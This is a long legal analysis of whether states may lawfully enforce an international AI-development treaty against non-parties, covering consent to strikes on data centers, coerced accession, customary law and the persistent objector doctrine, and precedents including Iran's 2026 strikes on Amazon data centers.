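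Kelsen's reading would not help an AI coalition even if it were correct. Article 2(6) is addressed to the UN, and a group of members cannot take on the UN's role by signing a separate treaty. The principles that non-members must respect include the ban on force but not a cap on AI training. Almost every state that could build a large data center is now a UN member, so the article would rarely apply.

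Article 75 of the Vienna Convention makes an exception for aggressor states. Some governments worried that the consent rules would let a defeated aggressor reject terms imposed on it after a war, so the article preserves any treaty obligation that arises for an aggressor from measures taken "in conformity with the Charter". Members of the Commission tied the exception to those measures because they feared that a state might call another an aggressor to escape an inconvenient treaty.

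If D invaded a neighbor to seize its chip factories, the Security Council could impose compute limits on D as part of the ceasefire, and those limits would bind D even though it had never agreed to them. But Article 75 applies only if D has committed aggression. A coalition cannot meet that condition by declaring in its own treaty that AI training is aggression, because D's training run would still not be an attack on anyone.

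### What the parties' promise leaves D free to do

The parties promise not to retaliate for Protective Actions, so if A bombs a data center in D, A can expect C not to impose sanctions on its own initiative. Without that promise, A might hesitate for fear of sanctions from its trading partners.

D never joined the treaty, so it has no obligations under it. A missile strike that destroys a data center in D would probably be an armed attack, so D could use necessary and proportionate force in self-defense, such as shooting at A's bombers. If A had announced further strikes, D would also have a strong case for attacking the bombers' base. Bombing A's own data centers as punishment would be unlawful.

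D could also ask other states for help. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that collective self-defense requires the victim to declare that it has been attacked and to request assistance. Any non-party could answer D's request without breaching the AI treaty.

A party that is also D's ally would be in a much worse position. Suppose C and D both belong to NATO and only C has joined the AI treaty. After A's strike, C's NATO membership would commit it to help D, but under Article XII a qualifying strike does not justify force. Joining the AI treaty may itself have breached Article 8 of the North Atlantic Treaty, in which members agree not to make conflicting agreements. C could argue that the AI treaty protects only strikes that are necessary and proportionate, and that A's was neither, but a government should not have to make that argument while an ally is under attack.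 A sentence in the AI treaty preserving each party's right to defend others would avoid the problem, but it would make Article XII less valuable to A.

### The risk to parties that help

A party that obeyed MIRI's duty to "assist, or not impede" by helping with an unlawful strike could itself owe reparation to D.

Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible for doing so if it knows the circumstances of the act and if the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. The second condition is easy to meet here because the ban on force binds both A and C. The Commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the act and that its help must contribute significantly, but need not be essential. C would be responsible only for its own contribution.

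The American bombing of Libya in April 1986 shows how this can affect allies. Some of the bombers took off from bases in Britain and had to fly around the Iberian Peninsula because France and Spain refused to let them cross their airspace. Libya accused Britain of sharing responsibility for the raid. Britain answered that the raid was lawful self-defense, which would mean Britain had not assisted a wrongful act. That November, the General Assembly condemned the attack and asked states not to provide help or facilities for aggression against Libya.

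| What C does | Risk to C if the strike is unlawful |
|---|---|
| Lends A an air base for the strike | Responsibility for assisting, and possibly for aggression |
| Opens its airspace or refuels the bombers | Responsibility for assisting, if it knows their mission |
| Tells A where D's chips are | Depends mainly on whether it knew A planned to bomb them |
| Supplies A's troops while they occupy a chip factory | Breach of Article 41, if the occupation is a serious breach of a peremptory norm |
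| Refuses to sell D chips | Usually none |

Lending a base carries the greatest risk because the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes letting another state use one's territory to commit aggression against a third state. C could not easily plead ignorance, since it would have joined a treaty that lists military strikes as a permitted measure. But a country that routinely shares intelligence with A has a better defense, because knowing that A might someday bomb a non-party is different from knowing about a particular raid.

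After a serious breach of a peremptory norm, Article 41 bars C from recognizing or supporting the results and requires it to cooperate with other states, through lawful means, to end the breach. A single strike on an empty building might not be a serious breach, but a bombing campaign against D's data centers probably would be.

C could refuse to help by relying on Article 103 of the Charter. It could also point out that Article I covers only "reasonable" measures, and an unlawful strike is hardly reasonable. C would not need this second argument if drafters replaced "reasonable" with "lawful" or copied the Antarctic Treaty's reference to the Charter.

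### States that join under threat

A coalition might try to avoid the problem by getting D to join. MIRI expects the United States and China to attract nearly every other country, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests offering states security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanctioning those that still refuse. Article XII adds a much stronger incentive to join, since a state outside the treaty could be bombed under rules it had no say in.

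Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the Charter's principles. The *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* confirms that the same rule covers one state forced into a treaty with many members. If D were forced to join, its accession would be void, but the treaty would stay in force among the others. D could not keep the parts it liked, because Article 44(5) rules out separating the clauses. D would not lose its claim by complying for several years. The Commission chose "void" so that a coerced state, once free of the threat, could decide as an equal whether to make a new agreement.

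Article 52 invalidates an agreement only if the threat that produced it was unlawful. In September 1994, Haiti's military rulers agreed to give up power while American paratroopers were already on their way. The Security Council had authorized force that July, so Article 52 would not have invalidated the agreement. If A threatens to strike D's data centers unless D joins within thirty days, and has no such authorization, the threat is unlawful because the strike would be.

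It is less certain that a strike clause in a published treaty would be enough to void D's accession. D would have to show that the clause amounted to a threat against it and that it joined because of that threat. A government that joined after two years of bargaining over chip supplies would struggle to show this. Iceland vaguely alleged such coercion over a 1961 fishing agreement with Britain, saying that the Royal Navy was protecting British trawlers off its coast when the agreement was reached. In 1973 the International Court of Justice accepted that an agreement made under a threat of force is void, but it would not act on a general charge without evidence. D's diplomats should therefore keep a record of who threatened what, and when.

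An accession that D made to escape a chip embargo, however, would normally be valid, because Article 52 does not expressly cover economic pressure. Some members of the Commission wanted it to cover a threat to strangle a country's economy, but the Commission left the meaning of unlawful force to the Charter. Nineteen states tried again at the conference that adopted the Convention, but they settled for a separate, non-binding declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion.

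The difference matters to the coalition because a strike on D's territory after D joins depends on D's consent. If A got that consent by threatening to bomb D, A cannot rely on it. Article 69 also denies the coercing state the Convention's protection for acts performed in good faith under a treaty later found invalid. Another party that knew nothing of the threats might have that protection, but relying on it when planning an air strike would be unwise.

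### Pressure without force

Besides refusing D chips and visas, the parties can lawfully make it expensive to stay outside in other ways, subject to their trade treaties and any other promises they have made to D. For example, they could:

- refuse to sell D chipmaking machines, spare parts or repairs;
- require buyers elsewhere not to resell chips or chipmaking machines to D;
- close their cloud computing and AI services to customers in D;
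- restrict imports from D, or withdraw trade preferences that no treaty guarantees;
- withhold aid or investment;
- watch its data centers by satellite and publish what they find.

In MIRI's draft, sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties face a "presumption of denial". Non-AI chips made with 28-nanometer or more advanced technology also need approval, and such chips are common in phones and cars. A coalition that withheld all of them would hurt much of D's economy. This might persuade D to join, but it would also strengthen D's complaint under trade law.

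The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, handles this better. Its parties restrict trade in those chemicals with non-parties, but may exempt a non-party that proves it meets the same standards. With a similar exemption, an AI coalition could more easily show that its embargo was meant to prevent dangerous training rather than to protect its own companies.

Nuclear exporters have used their control over supply to obtain commitments from India, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their controls. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction after India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspection and reaffirmed that it would not test again.

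## Holdout states and the growth of a general rule on AI

India has stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than half a century and is not bound by it. A state that stays out of an AI treaty could still be bound by the treaty's rules if they become customary law, as Article 38 of the Vienna Convention recognizes.

### How a treaty rule becomes custom

The International Court of Justice set out the test in 1969, in *North Sea Continental Shelf*. Germany could not agree with Denmark and the Netherlands on how to divide the seabed. A 1958 convention put such boundaries at an equal distance from both coasts unless the states agreed otherwise or special circumstances applied. Germany's coast curves inward, so this method would have left it a small share. Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it. Its neighbors argued that the equidistance rule had become customary law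 and applied to Germany anyway.

The court rejected the argument by eleven votes to six. It said that only a rule general enough to serve as law for everyone can make this change. Very wide and representative participation in the treaty might then be enough, if it included the states whose interests were "specially affected". Otherwise, state practice, including that of the specially affected states, had to be "extensive and virtually uniform" and show that states believed the law required it.

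Equidistance failed the test. Parties could opt out of it by reservation, and it applied only if they had not agreed otherwise. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen boundaries that followed the method, but more than half of the states concerned were parties to the convention or soon would be. There was no evidence that the others thought they were legally required to use it.

MIRI's training cap would probably also fail to become a general rule, because the Director-General can change the number at very short notice. A broader rule, such as one that no state may allow the development of a superintelligence humans can't control, would be a better candidate, but governments would argue about which training runs it covers.

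Wide membership in an AI treaty would also be limited evidence of a general rule. Richard Baxter, later a judge on the court, noted in 1970 that as more states join a treaty, it gets harder to show what the law is outside it. If 150 states joined an AI treaty and stayed below the cap, they would be keeping a promise to one another, so the coalition would need evidence from non-parties. Most of those would comply only because they have too few chips to exceed the cap. Just Security's *The 2018 Annual Report of the U.N. International Law Commission* explains that, under the Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law, states must act "with a sense of legal right or obligation", so compliance out of habit or inability doesn't count.

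The court faced a similar problem in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Some states argued that half a century without a nuclear attack showed that customary law banned such attacks. The nuclear powers replied that they had never needed to use the weapons and still might. The court found states "profoundly divided" and declined to infer a ban.

### The weight of the states with the chips

For a rule on advanced AI, the most obvious specially affected states are those with the most computing power. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as the two dominant players in AI development. A country with no large data centers could argue that losing control of a superintelligence would affect it just as badly. The Commission's commentary gives this argument some support by warning against equating "specially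 affected" with "powerful". Still, a rule against building something can hardly become general law while the only states able to build it reject the rule.

If both powers accepted the rule, custom could form quickly. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Soviet and American satellites passed over other countries without permission, and governments did not protest. Within a few years lawyers treated free passage through space as law. But that rule had the advantage of allowing what both superpowers wanted to do, whereas an AI rule would require the two powers to accept a limit on themselves.

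### Objecting in time

The International Law Commission's 2018 *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* states that customary rules bind all states and treats the persistent objector as an exceptional case. Under conclusion 15, a state is exempt from a new customary rule if it objected while the rule was forming, and only for as long as it maintains the objection.

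State D therefore has to object while the rule is still developing. An objection first made after the rule has formed, for example when D opens its first large data center, is too late. D must also express the objection clearly and make it known to other states, so a private complaint to one ally isn't enough. It doesn't have to repeat the objection constantly, but according to the Commission's commentary it should restate it when silence would suggest that it had changed its mind, for example at a conference that reaffirms the rule. D must also be broadly consistent. If it objected to the rule at the UN and then demanded that a rival obey it, other states could reasonably disregard the objection.

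A state cannot exempt itself from a peremptory norm by objecting to it. South Africa defended apartheid for decades, but other states never accepted that its objections exempted it from the ban on racial discrimination.

Lawyers usually trace the doctrine to the *Fisheries* case of 1951. Norway had closed off the waters along its northern coast to foreign trawlers by drawing straight lines, one of them 44 miles long, between headlands and islands. Britain argued that international law limited lines across bays to ten miles. The court found no such general rule. It added that the ten-mile limit would not have applied to Norway "in any event", because Norway had always opposed any attempt to apply it to its coast. Britain lost mainly because the court found no general rule, so the remark about Norway's objection was a fallback. The court had made a similar remark a year earlier about Peru's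 refusal to accept an alleged Latin American custom on diplomatic asylum.

Because courts have given the doctrine so little support, scholars have doubted how much it does in practice. Ted Stein reported in 1985 that, apart from those two cases, he had found no instance of a state claiming or receiving an exemption on this ground. Jonathan Charney argued the same year that objectors seldom hold out for long. The United States, Britain and Japan, for example, defended a three-mile territorial sea for decades while other countries claimed twelve, but all three eventually adopted twelve. In a later book on the doctrine, Green found more examples of states relying on it than Stein had. Stein expected governments to use it more often because they now make so many new rules openly at conferences, where they can see the rules developing.

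The nuclear-armed states anticipated that a general rule against their weapons might form. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France announced the same day that they would never join and "would not accept any claim" that the treaty contributed to customary law. China and Russia joined them in a similar statement in 2018. This response is a good model for an AI holdout because it rejects the legal claim as well as the treaty. It protects the five from a rule that binds everyone else, and it probably also makes a general rule unlikely to form at all, because so many specially affected states have objected.

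### What states have said about AI by late 2026

Britain has come closest to proposing a general rule. On November 30, 2026, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". Its four guardrails are the ability to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI away from bad actors.

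Burnham's call is evidence of what Britain would like the law or policy to be. He asked other governments to agree on a rule rather than accusing them of breaking one, which suggests that he does not think a binding rule exists yet. He told members of Parliament to see the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI" (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The compact would be stronger evidence of a legal rule if governments adopted it and later cited its first guardrail as a legal duty. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China, and the test in *North Sea Continental Shelf* implies the same.

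Those two governments have agreed on something narrower. After a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). This is the most promising practice so far, because both specially affected states took part. But it concerns who decides on an attack, and a company could train an uncontrollable model without any involvement in weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. India also called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict that month (Deccan Chronicle, *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts*, 2026).

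The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. Mentioning AI in a speech does not mean that a state accepts a duty to prevent its dangers. According to 尚 and 谭, France's foreign minister told the Security Council that September that AI capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand and control them, and urged states to write common rules within the UN. Russia prefers national controls, which would let each state define the rule for itself and leave other states very little to enforce.

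Recorded votes are easier to count but can mislead. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with more than forty abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft was about the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and development. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. No state was voting on whether anyone may build a superintelligence. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that a US-led resolution of March 2024 on safe and trustworthy AI had more than 120 co-sponsors. That resolution didn't ban any kind of model, and Assembly resolutions can't create customary law by themselves.

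Governments' domestic policies also count as state practice. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it lets them train the models. The United States and China allow their companies to continue building more capable systems. A general rule against superintelligence would need "virtually uniform" state practice, but most of the relevant practice permits its development.

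The United States is the clearest objector. In September 2025 its delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later he warned the Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the president's own view. The United States also did not join Germany, Canada and other countries when they called for a global oversight body that month, according to *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026).

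These statements are public and repeated, but they may not be clear enough, because they reject international institutions and a customary ban on uncontrolled superintelligence could exist without one. To preserve its freedom, the United States would be wise to deny that any such rule is forming, as the 2017 nuclear statement did. China is more open. It does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). That falls short of accepting a legal limit on its own laboratories.

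An adviser in December 2026 should therefore tell a government that no customary rule against building superintelligence exists yet. The adviser might also tell D to put its objections in writing now, since nobody can say exactly when an emerging rule becomes binding.

### A breach of the rule would not permit force

Suppose customary international law came to forbid uncontrolled superintelligence, and State D never objected. A company in D starts building such a system, and D's government lets it. D is in breach of international law even though it never joined the AI treaty. State A may demand that D stop the project and, if A counts as injured, may take non-forcible countermeasures.

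A still may not bomb the data center, because D's breach of the new rule doesn't release A from the ban on force. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel and killed more than forty sailors. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it had known of the mines and given no warning. But the court also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission three weeks after the explosions. Britain had pleaded self-help, and the court called the right of intervention it claimed "the manifestation of a policy of force".

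In *Nicaragua*, the court applied the same reasoning to broken commitments. The United States had accused Nicaragua of violating human rights and building up its army. The court answered that force was not an appropriate way to ensure respect for human rights, and that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted it. Even the duty to prevent genocide doesn't suspend the ban on force. In 2007 the court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, but said a state carrying out this duty may act only within the limits of international law.

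So a coalition that turned its compute cap into customary law over ten years would gain a stronger complaint against D and more ways to pressure it. It would not gain a right to bomb D unless it also changed the law on the use of force.

### What it would take to change the law on force

The law on the use of force exists in the Charter, in custom and, according to most lawyers, in a peremptory norm, and changing one doesn't automatically change the others. Johnston (2022), in *The impact of the coexistence of multiple norms from different sources*, argues that a new customary exception needs more support because of the peremptory norm, and that this norm has to change before the other rules or together with them. Otherwise, a new custom permitting strikes on data centers would conflict with a rule that ordinary custom can't displace.

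The Charter is a further obstacle because, on Johnston's account, a single UN member can block a reinterpretation by disagreeing, and D would presumably disagree with one that lets other states attack it.

Some practice suggests that a rule can apply despite a state's objection. In 1971 the International Court of Justice upheld the Security Council's practice of not treating a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although South Africa objected. However, South Africa objected long after the practice was settled, and the dispute was about how a UN body votes. Losing protection against attack would be a much larger change for a state, and a court would have good reason to require that state's agreement.

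The legal defense a coalition gives for its strikes also affects whether they support a new rule. In *Nicaragua*, the court explained that a state which breaks a rule but defends itself by citing an exception within that rule tends to confirm the rule. If A bombed D and told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defense, the strike would be poor evidence of a new right to destroy dangerous AI. For such a right to emerge, A would have to claim it openly, and other states would have to accept it as law. Silence can count as acceptance, but only if the silent governments were able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

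Supporters of humanitarian intervention never established a general rule permitting it. Nineteen member states, including three permanent members of the Security Council, supported NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. But in April 2000 the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, declared that the "so-called right of humanitarian intervention" had no legal basis. An AI coalition of about the same size as NATO was then would have to persuade many of the same governments, some of which would see their own future data centers as possible targets.

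The response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, shows how quickly states' views on self-defense can change. The Security Council reaffirmed the right of self-defense the next day, although the attackers were a terrorist group, and few governments objected when the United States invaded Afghanistan that October. Yet in 2004 the International Court of Justice still described Article 51 as covering an armed attack by one state against another, and lawyers still disagree about how much the law changed. States showed this flexibility after an attack that had killed nearly 3,000 people. A coalition that wants to destroy a data center before its model harms anyone would be asking them to drop the requirement of an attack altogether.

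A also could not avoid the ban by declaring itself a persistent objector. The ban formed decades ago, A accepted it by treaty when it joined the UN, and the doctrine does not exempt states from peremptory norms. D, by contrast, could object from the start if a customary right to bomb data centers began to form. A could then not rely on that right against D unless it had become part of a new peremptory norm.

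## Private data centers and the host state's permission

Companies own most of the data centers that could train an advanced AI model. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter protects these buildings even though companies have not joined the UN or any AI treaty, because it covers a state's whole territory, whoever owns the property on it. If State A bombs a company's data center in State D, A therefore uses force against D.

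The United States has acted on this understanding. In August 1998, it used cruise missiles to destroy Al-Shifa, a privately owned medicine factory in Sudan that it said was linked to nerve gas and al-Qaeda. It justified the strike to the Security Council as self-defense, which it would not have needed to do if the Charter did not cover force against a private factory.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers

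After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Iran fired drones and missiles at several Gulf states. On March 1, its drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belong to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged, possibly by a drone that landed nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers. Iran hit an Amazon site in Bahrain again on April 1, according to News On Air's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026).

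*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Iran also threatened a site much closer to the kind an AI treaty would cover. In April an Iranian general published satellite images of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi and said Iran would strike it if the United States bombed Iranian power plants (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

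Iran said that Amazon's centers supported its enemies' military operations. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, found no public evidence that any army was using these buildings. They also concluded that Iran's bombardment had started separate armed conflicts with the UAE and Bahrain. They reasoned, without relying on Amazon's nationality, that a state starts such a conflict by engaging in hostilities with another, and that many of Iran's targets in the two countries were not American bases.

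Klonowska and Schmitt did not address whether Iran had a right to use force at all, but the UN Security Council did. In *Resolution 2817* (2026), adopted on March 11, the Council condemned Iran's attacks "against the territories of" six Gulf states and Jordan, and affirmed the right of self-defense against those attacks. Thirteen members voted in favor, while Russia and China abstained, according to Arab News' *UN Security Council adopts resolution demanding end to Iran strikes* (2026). The resolution covers a whole campaign, including attacks on airports and homes, and never mentions data centers, so it is not a ruling on the Amazon sites. However, nothing in it gives foreign-owned buildings less protection.

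Iran's better argument was that the Gulf states had helped its attackers. Opinio Juris' *Gulf States and Iran* (2026) explains that Iran's right to use force on their territory depended on conduct attributable to those states. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, told Middle East Eye that the Gulf states had not attacked Iran and that no American attacks had come from their soil. Opinio Juris' *Attacking Foreign Bases in Self-Defence* (2026) reports the more cautious view that the American bases there had largely, but not entirely, stayed out of the attacks. If some bases did take part, Iran had at least an argument about those. An AI coalition would start from a weaker position than Iran, which was already under attack when it fired.

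The law of armed conflict would also apply to a strike on D's data center. It lets A's forces target only military objectives, and a building that serves only civilian customers isn't one, however dangerous its next model may be.

### What counts as permission

D can remove the problem by consenting to the specific operation, which is safer for A than relying on consent that D gave by treaty years earlier.

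Deeks (2013), in *Consent to the Use of Force and International Law Supremacy*, starts from consent that is voluntary, informed, and given in advance by someone entitled to bind the state. The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 20 of its Articles on State Responsibility adds that the state must actually have expressed its consent. A can't presume it on the grounds that D would have agreed if asked. For a data center, these conditions work out as follows:

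- The person who agrees must have the authority to do so. Deeks mentions an intelligence chief who authorizes a foreign operation that the prime minister seems to oppose. A could not safely rely on such a message.
- D must agree freely. The Nuremberg tribunal rejected the claim that Austria had consented to its annexation in 1938, because Germany had threatened to invade.
- The permission must be clear about what A may do. "We share your concern about this facility" does not invite an air strike.
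- It must come before the operation. If D approves afterward, it gives up its own claim against A, but the strike was still unlawful when A carried it out.
- A must stay within the limits that D sets, such as the place, the date and the method.

American drone strikes in Pakistan show what happens when a government consents in secret. For years Pakistani officials condemned the strikes in public while apparently allowing them in private. Deeks quotes *The Economist*'s remark that everyone involved kept "plausible deniability". According to American press reports in 2012, the CIA sent Pakistan's intelligence service a monthly fax describing the areas where it planned to strike. The service stopped replying after American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. American officials treated its silence, and the fact that Pakistan kept the airspace clear, as permission. In April 2012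 Pakistan's parliament called for an end to the strikes. This left the American case for consent weak, since the intelligence service's silence could hardly outweigh parliament's public demand.

Secret consent can still be valid. Deeks thinks governments would never accept a rule that made them publish such arrangements. But State A has to be able to prove the consent. The host state's president, fearing the voters, might privately ask State A to wreck a popular company's data center and then denounce State A at the United Nations. State A would need a signed document that it was willing to publish.

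Iraq gave its consent much more openly. After the Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014, Iraq asked for help in a letter to the UN. In a September letter, it told the Security Council that it had asked the United States to lead strikes on the group's bases with Iraq's "express consent". Iraq identified the enemy, the kind of operation and its purpose in that letter.

Iraq later invoked those limits. In December 2015 it complained to the Council that it had never approved the presence of Turkish troops near Mosul. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani outside Baghdad's airport. The killing fell outside Iraq's permission to fight the Islamic State, and Iraq protested that the United States had broken the conditions on which its forces were in the country.

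### What permission does not cure

In 2003 CIA officers seized a Muslim cleric, Abu Omar, on a street in Milan, reportedly with the consent of Italian officials. An Italian court later convicted twenty-three Americans in their absence, along with two Italians, because the abduction was a crime under Italian law. Foreign agents who wrecked a data center with a minister's private approval could also be prosecuted under the host state's criminal law.

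Deeks would go further and make the host's own law a condition of valid consent between states. On this view, a government can permit only what it could lawfully do itself, just as a seller can pass on only what the seller owns. If state A relied on host state D's consent alone, it would have a *duty to inquire* whether D regards the situation as a war or a police matter, which of D's laws apply, and whether those laws allow the operation. A could accept D's answers unless no reasonable state could reach them. If A never asked and the strike broke D's law, A would lose its defense of consent, and a later government of D could bring a claim.

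Deeks presents this as a reform, since current law normally lets A take D's consent at face value. Deeks acknowledges that the proposal has a practical weakness, because A will usually learn about D's law from the same officials whose authority is in doubt. The inquiry is still worth making because some answers are easy to find. The Philippine constitution, for example, allows foreign troops in the country only under a treaty that the Senate has approved.

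*Consent Is Not Enough* (Hathaway, Crootof and colleagues, 2016) reaches a similar limit on different grounds. (Oona Hathaway also led the 2013 article defending treaties that consent to intervention in advance.) Under the 1995 *Tadić* decision of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a government may treat violence inside its country as an armed conflict only if it faces an organized group and the fighting is intense enough. Below that threshold, human rights law applies, and police may kill only as a last resort to protect life. A host's consent removes the objection under Article 2(4), but it does not create an armed conflict, so the human rights limits on killing still apply.

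In January 2016, armed activists occupied the empty headquarters of an Oregon wildlife refuge. President Obama could not lawfully have ordered a drone strike on them, so he could not lawfully have invited Canada to carry one out.

Anders Henriksen, whom Hathaway and colleagues quote, thinks that valid consent always frees the acting state from responsibility for resorting to force, even if the host could not have used the same force itself. His view fits current law on whether a state may use force, but it does not change the human rights rules on how anyone may use it. Hathaway and colleagues argue that the acting state becomes responsible if it relies on consent that plainly violates the host's human rights duties. This argument is less certain, because it rests partly on Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which covers helping another state break the law, and they concede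 that the article does not directly apply to the state doing the bombing.

A company that trains a banned model employs engineers, lawyers and a few security guards, and it has attacked nobody, so neither D nor A, acting at D's invitation, can treat the training run as an armed conflict. D can get a warrant, arrest the managers, cut off the electricity or seize the chips, and it can ask foreign engineers or police officers to help. It can't bomb the building while staff are inside, so on both theories it can't authorize A to do so.

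Police may kill to save lives only if the danger is imminent and they have no gentler way to stop it. Supporters of strikes might argue that a superintelligence could kill everyone, but a government that controls its territory can nearly always turn off the power first. An air strike is therefore hardest to justify when the host state's consent is easiest to get. If a mutinous army unit occupies the site and fights off the police, however, D may use military force once the fighting is intense enough, and A may join in at D's request.

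If the building is empty, no lives are at stake and the question is mostly about property. On Deeks's approach, if D's government needs a court order to destroy private equipment, D must also get one before A may destroy it.

### The claim that the host is "unwilling or unable"

If D refuses, A might use an argument from counterterrorism. Some governments say that when a non-state group in one country attacks another country, the victim may strike the group there without the host's consent if the host is unwilling or unable to stop the group.

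The United States made this argument in September 2014 to extend its campaign against the Islamic State from Iraq, which had asked for help, to Syria, which had not. It told the UN that it was defending Iraq and that Syria was not dealing with the group's bases. Australia, Canada and Turkey sent letters with similar reasoning in 2015. Israel has also used the doctrine. But the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 states, declared in 2016 that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret Article 51 of the Charter.

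In *Israel, Qatar, and the Limits of Self-Defense*, Kutty (2025) concludes that most states have refused to endorse the doctrine, and notes that Pakistan and Yemen condemned American strikes that relied on it. Their protests are mixed evidence, because both governments had apparently allowed some of those strikes, and Yemen's president had promised to keep claiming the American missiles were his own. Still, the doctrine is not settled law.

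Even supporters of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine use it to decide *where* a state may defend itself after an attack. Deeks describes it as covering imminent threats from groups that "already have undertaken armed attacks" from the host's territory. A company training a model has not carried out an armed attack. Without the requirement of a prior attack, any state that rejected the AI treaty would count as "unwilling."

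The doctrine would fit better if the company used its model to attack A, shutting down hospitals and power stations and killing many people, and D did nothing. A government that accepts the doctrine could then claim a right to disable the system to prevent another attack, though it would normally have to ask D to act first. If the model had escaped the company's control and caused the deaths by itself, A would also face the problem of showing that anyone had carried out an armed attack.

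Israel's strike on Doha, Qatar, shows how other states may react when a host state has not consented to an attack on its territory. On September 9, 2025, Israeli aircraft attacked Hamas officials there, killing five Hamas members and a Qatari security officer. Qatar was mediating in the Gaza war and had openly hosted Hamas's political office since 2012, with the tacit agreement of Israel and the United States. Kutty argues that Israel never showed that Qatar was letting Hamas launch attacks from its territory.

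All fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the strike, though their statement did not name Israel. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later apologized to Qatar and said that Israel did not plan to violate Qatari sovereignty again. President Trump then promised to treat any armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States.

Israel could at least cite Hamas's October 2023 massacre to justify its strike in Qatar. A coalition that bombed a software company would have no comparable attack to cite. However, Qatar had unusually powerful friends, including the United States, which has its largest base in the region there. D could not count on the same support. Few governments objected, for example, when American commandos entered Pakistan to kill bin Laden.

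### An American data center in a Gulf state

Suppose D is a Gulf state outside the AI treaty, and an American company owns a data center there. The company rents most of the building to a French developer, which is training a model above the treaty's cap. Banks and hospitals in neighboring countries rent the rest. A wants to destroy the building, and the United States approves.

Only D's permission can make the strike lawful. The United States has authority over the company but not over D's territory, so it cannot consent to the strike, and neither can France. If D is a federation, A must ask the government that has the power to consent. In the UAE, for example, the federal authorities control defense and foreign affairs, so the ruler of a single emirate could not consent alone, although every ruler of Abu Dhabi since 1971 has also been the federal president.

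The company can't authorize A to bomb the data center, but it can switch off its own machines, which is not a use of force. The United States could order it to cut off the French developer, or could enforce conditions attached to the chips' export licenses. D might resist, as Britain and France did in 1982 when the Reagan administration tried to stop American companies' European subsidiaries from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Both governments ordered companies to honor their contracts, and the United States backed down that November. Even so, a legal dispute over an American order would do far less harm than an air strike.

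If A bombs the building without D's consent, D may defend itself and may ask others for help. Britain intercepted Iranian drones in 2026 on this basis, at the request of Gulf states, and according to Just Security such measures appear lawful. The United States would not automatically have its own right of self-defense. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that an attack on an American-owned tanker that did not fly the American flag was not in itself an attack on the United States.

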